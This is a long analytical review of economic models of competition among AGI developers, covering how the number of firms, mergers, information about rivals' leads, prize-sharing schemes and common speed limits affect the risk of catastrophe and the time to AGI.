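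The executives may believe their own warnings even though their firms keep racing. Three months before these calls, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda argued that a firm may think the race is bad for it, keep racing because its rivals do, and ask for a rule that would slow everyone. A common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that a company's support for regulation may reflect self-interest and not only public spirit.

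In the three-firm example, if one firm cuts its speed share from 30.8 to 10 percent and the others do not respond, its payoff drops from −0.308 to −0.338. If a rule holds all three to 10 percent, each firm's payoff rises to −0.25. A purely selfish firm would therefore lobby for the rule while refusing to slow down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Cory Doctorow and by Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The race model doesn't rule this out. In the worked example, a fourth firm lowers the payoff of the other three whether it takes a share of their resources or brings its own, so the incumbents would want to keep it out. Doing so would also lower the risk.

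The specific rules companies ask for are better evidence of their motives than their general support for regulation. A limit on the speed of every developer, including the leader, fits Bueno de Mesquita's explanation. Licences or fixed compliance costs, which a large company can easily afford and a new one can't, fit the critics' explanation better. Many proposals would do some of both. An executive may also sincerely believe that their company is more careful than its rivals. That would be a reason to race, but the worked example leaves it out because its firms are identical.

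### Entrants that bring their own resources

The fragmentation result assumes that developers share a fixed pool of resources. This roughly holds if a new developer hires researchers from existing laboratories and rents chips that those laboratories would have used. If it brings money, chips and staff that would not otherwise have gone into AGI development, the pool grows and the assumption fails.

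The worked example can be solved both ways. Suppose each firm has 0.5 units of resources, as in the two-firm case, and every entrant brings another 0.5:

| Firms | Conditional risk, fixed pool | Conditional risk, own resources | Expected wait, fixed pool | Expected wait, own resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 65.4% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
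| 5 | 87.0% | 67.4% | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The wait is in arbitrary units of time and assumes that the industry's rate of discovery equals its total spending on speed. The speed shares are the same in both cases. A third firm adds 14 percentage points to the risk when the pool of resources is fixed, but only 3 when it brings its own. About four-fifths of the increase in the fixed-pool case therefore comes from each firm having a smaller safety budget, and the rest from firms putting a larger share of their budget into speed.

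Entrants shorten the time to AGI more when they bring their own resources. Five such firms reach AGI more than three times as fast as two, which leaves society less time to prepare. Conditional risk does not account for this disadvantage.

Whether a new developer takes inputs from its rivals or adds to the total supply depends on the input and the time scale. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) cites an analysis that attributes the industry's concentration to the rising fixed costs of training, a shortage of high-quality data and intense competition for talent. The supply of experienced researchers and advanced chips is hard to increase quickly, so over a year or two an entrant probably takes most of them from its rivals. Over a decade, high salaries attract more students to the field and high chip prices lead companies to build new factories. Money is the easiest input to bring in from outside, but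 in the short run much of it only raises the price of the others.

A merger does not destroy the firms' resources, so a model of consolidation can reasonably keep the resource pool fixed. Blocking a well-funded entrant, however, keeps some resources out of AGI development altogether, so the fixed-pool figures would overstate the effect on conditional risk.

Gan also lets each laboratory keep its own compute as others join. The result then depends on how the danger grows. In the baseline, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. As the number rises, each laboratory accounts for a smaller share of that hazard and so races harder. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories and 75 percent with three.

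Gan also considers laboratories that each carry a fixed hazard of their own. Adding a laboratory then changes only the contest for the prize, because the others still take into account the same share of the danger they create. Another rival gives each laboratory more chances to take the prize from someone else, but it also makes the prize smaller relative to what all the laboratories together would lose in a catastrophe. When the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps whoever wins, the pressure from the contest peaks at three laboratories and then declines, so each laboratory may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan computes, from one laboratory to five, because more systems can go wrong.

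### The case for merging developers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In the worked example, going from three equal firms to two with the same pool cuts the conditional risk from 77 to 62.5 percent.

In practice, a merger would usually leave firms of unequal size. Suppose two of the three firms merge, and each firm still loses 0.5 in a catastrophe. The merged firm, with two-thirds of the pool, wins 68 percent of the time, and its AGI carries a 47 percent risk. The smaller firm's AGI carries a 73 percent risk. The overall risk is 55 percent, which is lower than with two equal firms because the firm with the larger safety budget is also more likely to win.

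The example is not useful for understanding a complete monopoly. With one firm, the formula gives a speed share of zero, because a firm that has no rivals and loses nothing by delaying would wait forever. Fudenberg and Koh model a monopolist more usefully in *Racing to Ruin*. Their monopolist keeps developing until the proportional gain in profit from going a little further no longer exceeds the hazard. They prove that two competing firms never stop earlier than the monopolist, provided that a rival's progress does not reduce a firm's proportional gain from its own progress.

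In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist is at least as cautious as competing firms, but the difference may be small. When firms can see at once that a rival has stopped, there is a limit to how far they will go, and in several versions of the model this limit is close to the point where a monopolist would stop. If this is right, better monitoring could achieve much of what a merger would. A monopolist may still go much further than the public would choose, because it considers only its own profits and ignores losses to everyone else.

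Much of the benefit in the worked example comes from combining safety budgets, which separate firms could also do by sharing their safety results. Suppose every unit of safety spending by any firm protects whichever AGI arrives first. Each firm then relies partly on the others' safety work and shifts toward speed, so the speed share is (*n* − 1)/(1.5*n*), or 44 percent with three firms and 53 percent with five. The conditional risk happens to equal the speed share in this case, so five firms that share everything they learn about safety would run a lower risk than two equal firms that share nothing. The value of winning would be positive for any number of firms.

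Such complete sharing is an ideal, because a safety method that suits one developer's models may not suit another's, and publishing it may reveal how the models work. Still, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that laboratories collaborate on safety research while remaining separate companies, which would preserve more competition than a merger. Several developers have already adopted common safety measures, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

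### Higher prices and concentrated power

The worked example leaves out customers, who would face higher prices after consolidation. In a simple textbook model, firms sell identical services that cost nothing to supply, each firm chooses its quantity, and the price is one minus the total quantity sold. Three firms charge 0.25, two charge 0.33 and a monopolist charges 0.50. Consumers' total gain, the difference between what the services are worth to them and what they pay, falls by 21 percent when three firms become two and by 56 percent when three become one. Customers may also have less variety, and firms may face less pressure to improve their products.

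A merger that raises prices could still benefit society if it made a large enough catastrophe less likely. If the higher prices did 1 percent as much harm as the catastrophe would, the merger would break even by lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. However, the price increase would be fairly certain, while the reduction in risk is an estimate from a model.

Consolidation could also intensify the race, because a merger can increase the prize for winning while reducing the number of competitors. *Beyond Monoliths* describes AI companies as already expecting the developer of the most capable general model to capture most of the market. If governments signal that they will tolerate a monopoly, they raise the profits the winner can expect, and therefore the reward for speed.

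The risk of concentrated power is harder to include in the calculation. A company that controlled the only AGI might not need most workers, and could have more bargaining power with governments than any company before it. If AGI also weakened the elections, courts and regulators that might restrain the company, society might be unable to undo the merger later. In race models, a safe AGI is a success no matter who owns it, so the models leave out this risk.

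The risk that a sole developer's owner permanently seizes power could change whether consolidation is better overall. Suppose that merging several developers into one lowers the probability of a technical catastrophe by 20 percentage points but raises the probability of such a seizure by 40. If the seizure would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can estimate either probability with much confidence. The first effect may plausibly be larger, but an argument for consolidation that leaves out the second is incomplete.

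### When competition makes AI products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can increase spending on safety. In the paper's economic model, one company provides a language model and several firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and the chatbot might damage an agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The analysis covers errors of this kind and excludes catastrophic risks.

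The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, for example with its own customer data, and finally how much to produce. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. Accidents raise a firm's cost per unit sold, so a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its competitors.

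Firms usually invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because part of each firm's gain is business taken from the others, which adds nothing to the total. Tsoy's formulas give the following levels when the firms' products are moderately similar (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data. The levels are scaled so that the two-firm equilibrium equals 100, and they assume the provider contributes little enough that the firms still invest themselves.

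| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data behind each firm's product | 100 | 83 |
| Amount that would maximize industry profit | 87 | 54 |

With five firms, each invests less in safety than it would with two, because it sells less and has less to protect, but its investment is further above the level that is best for the industry. Tsoy's result that competition raises safety investment therefore applies to a comparison with what the same firms would choose if they coordinated. Adding firms can lower each firm's investment.

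The number of firms has the opposite effect on the provider, whose safety training improves every firm's product. This training becomes more valuable as the number of firms grows, and with enough firms the provider may do so much that the firms do none themselves. From that point, adding firms raises the total amount of safety training. But the provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

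Competition rewards a firm for whatever takes business from its rivals. Firms in Tsoy's market compete by making safer products, because the firm that causes an accident pays for it. Developers in the AGI race compete on speed instead, and the harm from haste falls on every firm. Tsoy's firms can also buy more safety data whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, whereas developers in the race models have to divert resources from speed to safety.

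The harms from advanced AI that worry most people fall at various points between these two cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. A company whose chatbot insults its customers hears about it quickly, but the victim of an intimate image made with an AI tool is often not a customer. Competition for customers therefore gives the company little reason to prevent such images.

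*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that catastrophic risks are more neglected than frequent but less serious ones. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included frequent but less serious problems, such as biased decisions, that share hardly changed, but fewer respondents answered "much more". This is fairly weak evidence, and it concerns experts' opinions rather than companies' spending.

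Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, so the number of firms in it is the number of businesses that use a language model. The model does not show that more AGI developers would make AGI safer.

### Lessons for merger policy

Competition authorities normally ask whether a merger would raise prices, reduce choice or slow innovation. The race models give them a reason to consider catastrophic risk as well, and to be less sure that faster innovation is a benefit. The argument for consolidation applies only to the few developers that might build AGI. A merger between two companies that sell chatbots to travel agencies would have the usual drawbacks and, by Tsoy's account, could weaken a useful incentive for safety.

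An authority reviewing a merger would need to know what the merged company will do with its resources. In the models, the company spends more on safety because it faces less pressure. A real company might close one of its two safety teams as a duplicate, or use the combined chips for one larger training run. The authority could make approval depend on a minimum level of safety spending, but it would then have to check that the spending made the systems safer.

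Rivals outside the authority's reach also matter. If a country's three developers merge into one while two foreign developers remain, the race has three participants instead of five. The merger might help, but much less than it would in a closed national market.

No authority could use the critical market size as a legal threshold, because small changes in the size of the prize, the loss from a catastrophe or how much safety a given budget buys can move it by several firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a static game, in which firms decide only once. Over time, firms could watch each other and slow down together, which is probably easier with three firms than with ten. That would be another argument for a small number of firms, but the static model cannot establish it.

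Dziuda suggested to the Harris School of Public Policy that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. A government that did this would be choosing and funding the winners, so it would have to deal with their prices and political influence.

Agreements between separate companies might achieve some of the same benefits. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance that applies a *rule of reason* to qualifying research joint ventures and work on standards, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from price fixing. The White House accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who meet to discuss safety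 can also discuss prices, so Gan does not claim that exempting such meetings from antitrust law would be harmless.

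## The prize, the size of the lead and what rivals know

Two industries with the same number of developers can compete very differently. In examples from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of catastrophe ranged from 10 to 67 percent when two developers knew each other's capabilities. How hard developers race depends on how often a small lead decides the outcome, how far ahead the leader is, and how much more the winner gets than the loser.

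### How much a small lead decides

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how often the better performer wins. Suppose two developers are evenly matched and both know it. If one lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × *m*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × enmity. But the developer would win half the time anyway, and its AGI would then be more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 2/(*m* × enmity). With an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched developers take every precaution if *m* is 2, but choose a safety level of only 0.22 if *m* is 10.

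A known lead changes this. The risks below come from solving the same model, again with an enmity of 0.9. A lead of 1 equals what a developer would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Decisiveness | Risk when level | Risk with a lead of 0.5 | Risk with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |

In the two more decisive races, the danger is greatest when rivals are evenly matched, and a big lead lets the leader be careful. When luck matters more, a lead slightly increases the danger. The trailing developer skimps on safety because it bears the extra risk only if it wins, which is unlikely.

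Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposite effects. Developers usually take fewer risks when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect often makes openness more dangerous than a race in which each developer knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness (*m*). In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

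As luck starts to matter more in deciding who wins, evenly matched rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly restore their precautions, because a small cut in safety no longer improves their chances much. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's capabilities keeps taking risks for longer, because its rival could be too far ahead to catch or equally weak.

Whether AGI will be a decisive race is an open question. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same model, suggests two possibilities. If applying more computing power to known methods is enough, the developer with the most compute will probably win, and the race is decisive. If AGI requires a new idea, a smaller laboratory might find it first. The draft concludes that hiding one's performance lowers the risk in the first case, but that sharing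 it is usually better in the second.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they knew roughly what a bomb would take. The United States then spent heavily on the project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it gave safety less weight as success became more likely. AGI development could similarly become more dangerous once the remaining steps are clear.

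Secrecy can also lead developers to believe that a rival is ahead when it is not. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the Soviet Union's output of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race shows how a country can respond to a small gap that everyone can see. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months.

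Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not a test of it. The missile and space cases also show governments hurrying, but provide much less evidence about which precautions the governments dropped.

### When the laggard takes the larger risk

A developer that knows more about a technology can often make it both more powerful and safer, whereas in the models above safety only slows a developer down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Once it reaches the highest of three knowledge levels, it can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by the enmity, which is below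 1.

The laggard's choice is easy to approximate. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, there is a probability *q* that this settles the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster, and the probability of disaster is *r*. Deploying saves the laggard the cost of losing with probability *q* − *r*, and replaces a defeat with something worse with probability *r*. This is worthwhile if

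*enmity × q > r*.

With an enmity of 0.3 and a *q* of 50 percent, the laggard deploys if the risk of disaster is below 15 percent. In the full model, which accounts for later periods and the leader's own risks, the cut-off is about 17 percent.

The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile and fairly capable. If it has a reasonable chance of success, it may deploy a system it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that would accept its rival's victory waits. One whose technology would hardly ever work gives up, and the race is then often at its safest.

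If a laggard deploys even while it is behind, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a laggard that catches up can match its old system's power with a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate, a close race is riskier, because the laggard waits while it is behind and starts to deploy once it draws level.

An AGI developer that catches up through its own research probably learns something about safety along the way. One that catches up by buying more chips or stealing a rival's model may gain the capability without that knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about close rivals is more relevant in that case.

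It also matters whether a less advanced system can do serious harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The follower's racing is harmless while the follower is behind, because only the most advanced system creates danger. Roussel and colleagues similarly describe a laggard that races and a leader that pauses, but in their account the laggard's racing can end in catastrophe because the laggard might win.

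Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states become more willing to deploy it. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the cautious version of the technology carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a 21 percent risk, both states wait, and they deploy the cautious version only if the laggard catches up. By the model's formulas, the overall risk is then about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the most powerful version's risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once and the overall risk rises to 17 percent. Even cutting it to 5 percent would leave the overall risk slightly higher than before the research.

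The first of these figures assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might not do. The effect is also less likely between bitter enemies. They would often deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is a clear gain. The result is a weak argument against safety research in general, but a better one against publicizing a partial fix that makes a reckless option look acceptable.

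### Moving first when everyone shares the ruin

The economist David Tan's model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is about the prize. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the probability that the AGI is safe, *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

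- moving first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- moving second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The shared loss cancels, so moving first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the *suicide region*, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

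Suppose the winner takes everything, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deploying costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 20. Players deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until the prize reaches 6.25. With a prize of 3, the first mover expects to lose 2.6, but the second mover expects to lose 4.

If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 40, the upper threshold rises to 11.25 and the lower one stays where it was. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't make players deploy any sooner in this model. It widens the range of prizes for which deploying is a mistake that they make anyway. (The paper's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order.)

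The probability of catastrophe, unlike its size, does not cancel completely, because an unsafe AGI brings no prize. If players come to think the AGI has only a 0.4 probability of being safe, the threshold for deploying doubles to 2.5. Tan predicts that a *warning shot*, a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. That follows if players learn from the disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they also learn that one is more likely, they should become somewhat more cautious even in Tan's model.

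The cancellation is also incomplete if holding back lowers a player's expected loss, either because its rival may not deploy after all or because the disaster would hit the developer responsible harder. The table shows how large the prize must be before a player deploys, with the other numbers as before:

| Share of the expected loss that a player faces even if it holds back | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
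|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 51.25 |

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only in the top row. If holding back spares a player even a tenth of the expected loss, a large enough catastrophe becomes a strong deterrent. This is one reason Tan's conclusion differs from that of Roussel and colleagues, who find that worse catastrophes favour a pause. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if the player does not.

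A small difference in the other direction speeds up the race. If each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, deploying first adds a benefit of *D* times the difference in probability, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. Suppose a player gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 percent. If *D*, the cost of a catastrophe, is 20, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The player would then deploy first even if the prize were worthless, and the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger its incentive to deploy first. Both players can believe that their own AGI is safer, so at least one of them may be wrong.

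The neutral result is therefore fragile. When the possible loss is enormous, the decision may depend on slight differences in who would suffer it and who would cause it, and few people would claim to know these to within a few percentage points. Tan's model explains well why fear of a catastrophe need not stop a race, but it is weak evidence that fear could never stop one.

Tan also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing. The threshold for deploying rises from 1.25 to 2.5 if the second mover gets a quarter of the prize, and to 6.25 if it gets 40 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. AI may improve continuously, with no single step that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Military strength may still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. Rivals may also be able to steal the leader's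 model. These reasons concern states, and a company might lose most of its market well before any country lost its independence. The effect of theft is also mixed, because it makes a lead less valuable but keeps rivals close together.

### Sharing the winnings

If developers race because the winner gets so much more than the loser, dividing the prize should slow them down. Tan calculates how large the second mover's share must be before the players deploy only when it is good for the two of them together. It is

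*(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]*,

or 44 percent in the example above. With a larger possible loss, the share approaches one half. At exactly one half, neither player deploys at any price, because each would rather let the other pay the cost of deploying. That would also block an AGI that was safe and very valuable. Tan regards too much delay as the lesser error, since its costs are finite and recoverable, but people who die waiting for a cure do not recover them.

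A *windfall clause* divides the prize differently. Developers promise in advance that whoever wins will give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. In Bova and colleagues' extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner gives away a fraction *τ*. The developers' attitude to the donation is *g*, which is 0 if they value it as much as keeping the money and 1 if they think it as bad as a catastrophe. The clause reduces their enmity by a factor of

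*(1 − τ) / (1 − τg)*.

In the earlier example with known capabilities, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chose a safety level of 0.3. If *g* is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize raises this to 0.48, and a pledge of about 80 percent raises it to 1. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.30 to 0.68, because a smaller prize it is certain to collect is worth more than a larger one it will probably destroy.

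Developers would want to join in many cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they must decide before they know who is ahead, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and enmity is 0.5. Two developers would be willing to pledge the entire prize if *g* is below about 0.4. With five developers the limit rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they disliked the good causes somewhat more than losing to a rival. After learning who is ahead, most would still prefer to have the clause, although the leader might ask for a smaller pledge.

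In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, which prevents free-riding but lets a single developer block it. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway has nothing to gain from signing. If the top two are almost level, with a lead of 0.01 instead of 0.3, full safety requires a pledge of 99 percent of the prize. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner with AGI might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

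The model also assumes that the whole prize can be given away, but political influence and military power are harder to donate than money. If 30 percent of the prize cannot be donated, the pledge cannot exceed 70 percent, and the safety level in the example rises no higher than 0.72. A windfall clause therefore seems better suited to companies that want profits than to governments that fear domination.

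The recipient also matters, because money given to a rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by both taking from the winner and compensating the loser. In Tan's model, giving the rival 44 percent of the prize has the same effect as donating 89 percent to outside causes that both players value equally. But the donation would be easier to defend in public and would spread the benefits of AGI beyond the industry.

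### What to measure before calling a race intense

A race is intense when a developer would move more slowly, or more safely, if it had less to fear from rivals. Fast progress alone does not show this, because a developer with no rivals might also move quickly if it thought the danger was small or the benefits were large.

The lead is best expressed in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures it by how long a follower would need to close the gap if the leader stopped. This can differ from how far behind the follower is today, because a follower that mostly copies the leader would lose its source and take longer to catch up than one that does its own research. An analyst should also find out how large each developer *believes* the gap to be, since American missile policy in the late 1950s followed a badly mistaken belief about the gap with the Soviet Union.

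Past leads offer some evidence on how decisive small advantages are. If the developer with the most compute nearly always has the best model a year later, small advantages probably matter a great deal, but luck or imitation plays a larger part if the leader changes often. This is only a rough guide, because the last steps to AGI could be more decisive than any so far.

The size of the prize is harder to observe, but the revenue of the second- and third-placed developers gives some idea of what losers currently keep. Investors' valuations may show whether they expect this to last. Interviews and internal documents could show how much safer each developer thinks it is than its rivals, and whether a developer that was behind would consider releasing a system early because it saw no other way to win. Gan's simulations represent much of this with a single number, the sensitivity of the contest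 for the prize.

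## Estimating how much competition speeds up development

The models described so far mostly predict the direction in which competition pushes developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to estimate how strong that effect is. In the main scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a speed limit binding all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

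### The parts of the model

The race covers a *takeoff period* that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American developers. A capability index, *F*, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second.

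Each laboratory's compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. If *x* is its speed share, capability grows at the rate

*dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)*,

where *φ(F)* is the productivity of research carried out with a model of capability *F*. Better models speed up research, so *φ* is ten times as high at the end of the period as at the start. The square root means that four times the research compute gives only twice the speed. At full speed, with half of its compute in capability research, a laboratory needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and 3 for the second.

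With Gan's numbers, the time to finish, *T* months, follows from

*2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)*.

Cutting the speed share from 50 to 25 percent adds only four months, because a laboratory that reaches each stage later has more compute by then.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard of every later model. A laboratory that gives safety 5 percent of its compute adds 0.086 units to *S* each month, which halves the hazard at any given stage in about eight months. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute. The other half increases with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so quadrupling that share makes *S* grow 1.5 times as fast. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a laboratory using all its compute for safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months.

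The hazard itself has two sources. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability, however slowly the laboratory makes it. Together they give

*hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)*,

where *h* sets the state hazard and *k* the step hazard. Slowing down prolongs the exposure to state hazard, but the laboratory then takes each step with more safety knowledge. In the main scenario the two sources contribute equally at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the index. The cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

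Finally, the laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by *e^κ*, where *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead improves the odds by about 8 percent, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win the prize 55 percent of the time.

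### When a laboratory stops slowing down

Each laboratory chooses one speed share and keeps it for the whole period. Its payoff is the probability that no catastrophe happens, multiplied by a discount for late arrival and by the expected value of what it owns at the end. This expected value is *B*, the value of the business that every surviving laboratory keeps, plus the laboratory's chance of winning the prize multiplied by the prize's value, *Π*.

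Let *V* be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard falls if all *N* laboratories take one month longer. Gan calls it the *value of a month*. To find the equilibrium, suppose all laboratories move at the same speed and one of them considers arriving a month later.

1. Each laboratory causes 1/*N* of the hazard, so the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by *V*/*N*. The laboratory's expected payoff rises in the same proportion.
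2. Waiting lowers its payoff by the monthly discount rate, *r*.
3. Its chance of winning was 1/*N* and falls by *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the laboratory's expected holdings, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives a loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake.
4. The laboratory stops slowing down when gain and loss are equal. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

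*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the *hurdle*. A month of delay is not worth it to a racing laboratory unless it reduces the hazard by at least the hurdle.

In the main scenario, *N* is 3 and *r* is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The prize is worth three times *B*, so *π* is 0.5. The hurdle is then

0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

The 0.25 comes from ordinary discounting, the 0.50 from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and the 7.5 from the contest between the laboratories.

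The third step is easier to understand from one laboratory's position. If it arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting reduces the payoff by another 0.25 percent. To make up for the total loss of 2.75 percent, the delay has to reduce the hazard by three times as much, because two thirds of the benefit goes to the laboratory's rivals.

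A common rule delays every laboratory equally. One of them still wins the prize, so the risk of losing the race no longer matters to the industry as a whole, and the industry counts the full reduction in hazard. The condition becomes *V* = *r*, and the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, one thirty-third of its level when laboratories race.

### What the scenario predicts

| | Speed share | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
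|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

With four or more laboratories, the share going to speed reaches its maximum, while 5 percent still goes to safety and nothing goes to customers. The laboratories can accept this only because their payoffs exclude revenue during the race.

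The contest affects the speed share much more than the length of the takeoff period. Halving *κ* cuts the share for three laboratories from 50 to 8 percent, but the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 to 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent. Doubling *κ* raises the share to its 95 percent ceiling.

Even at a speed share of 0.06 percent, development continues, because growth in compute makes up for much of the cut. Over 69 months, compute grows about 2,900-fold, so near the end each laboratory uses over three times as much research compute as a racing laboratory does at the start. This requires compute to keep growing at the same pace for almost six years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute recently grew about fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes. Much of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's supply,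 which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time of new computing capacity worldwide at nine months. If each laboratory's compute doubled every nine months and full speed still took 18 months, a speed share of 0.06 percent would stretch the period to about 88 months.

The 69-month figure also depends on the discount rate, because the common rule extends development until another month would reduce the hazard by less than that rate. If the industry discounted the future at 9 percent a year instead of 3, the best common rule would take 55 months and leave a 12 percent risk.

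Foreign rivals could limit the delay much more. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If that means a common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the rule lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, a reduction of 28 percentage points, compared with 69 without this limit.

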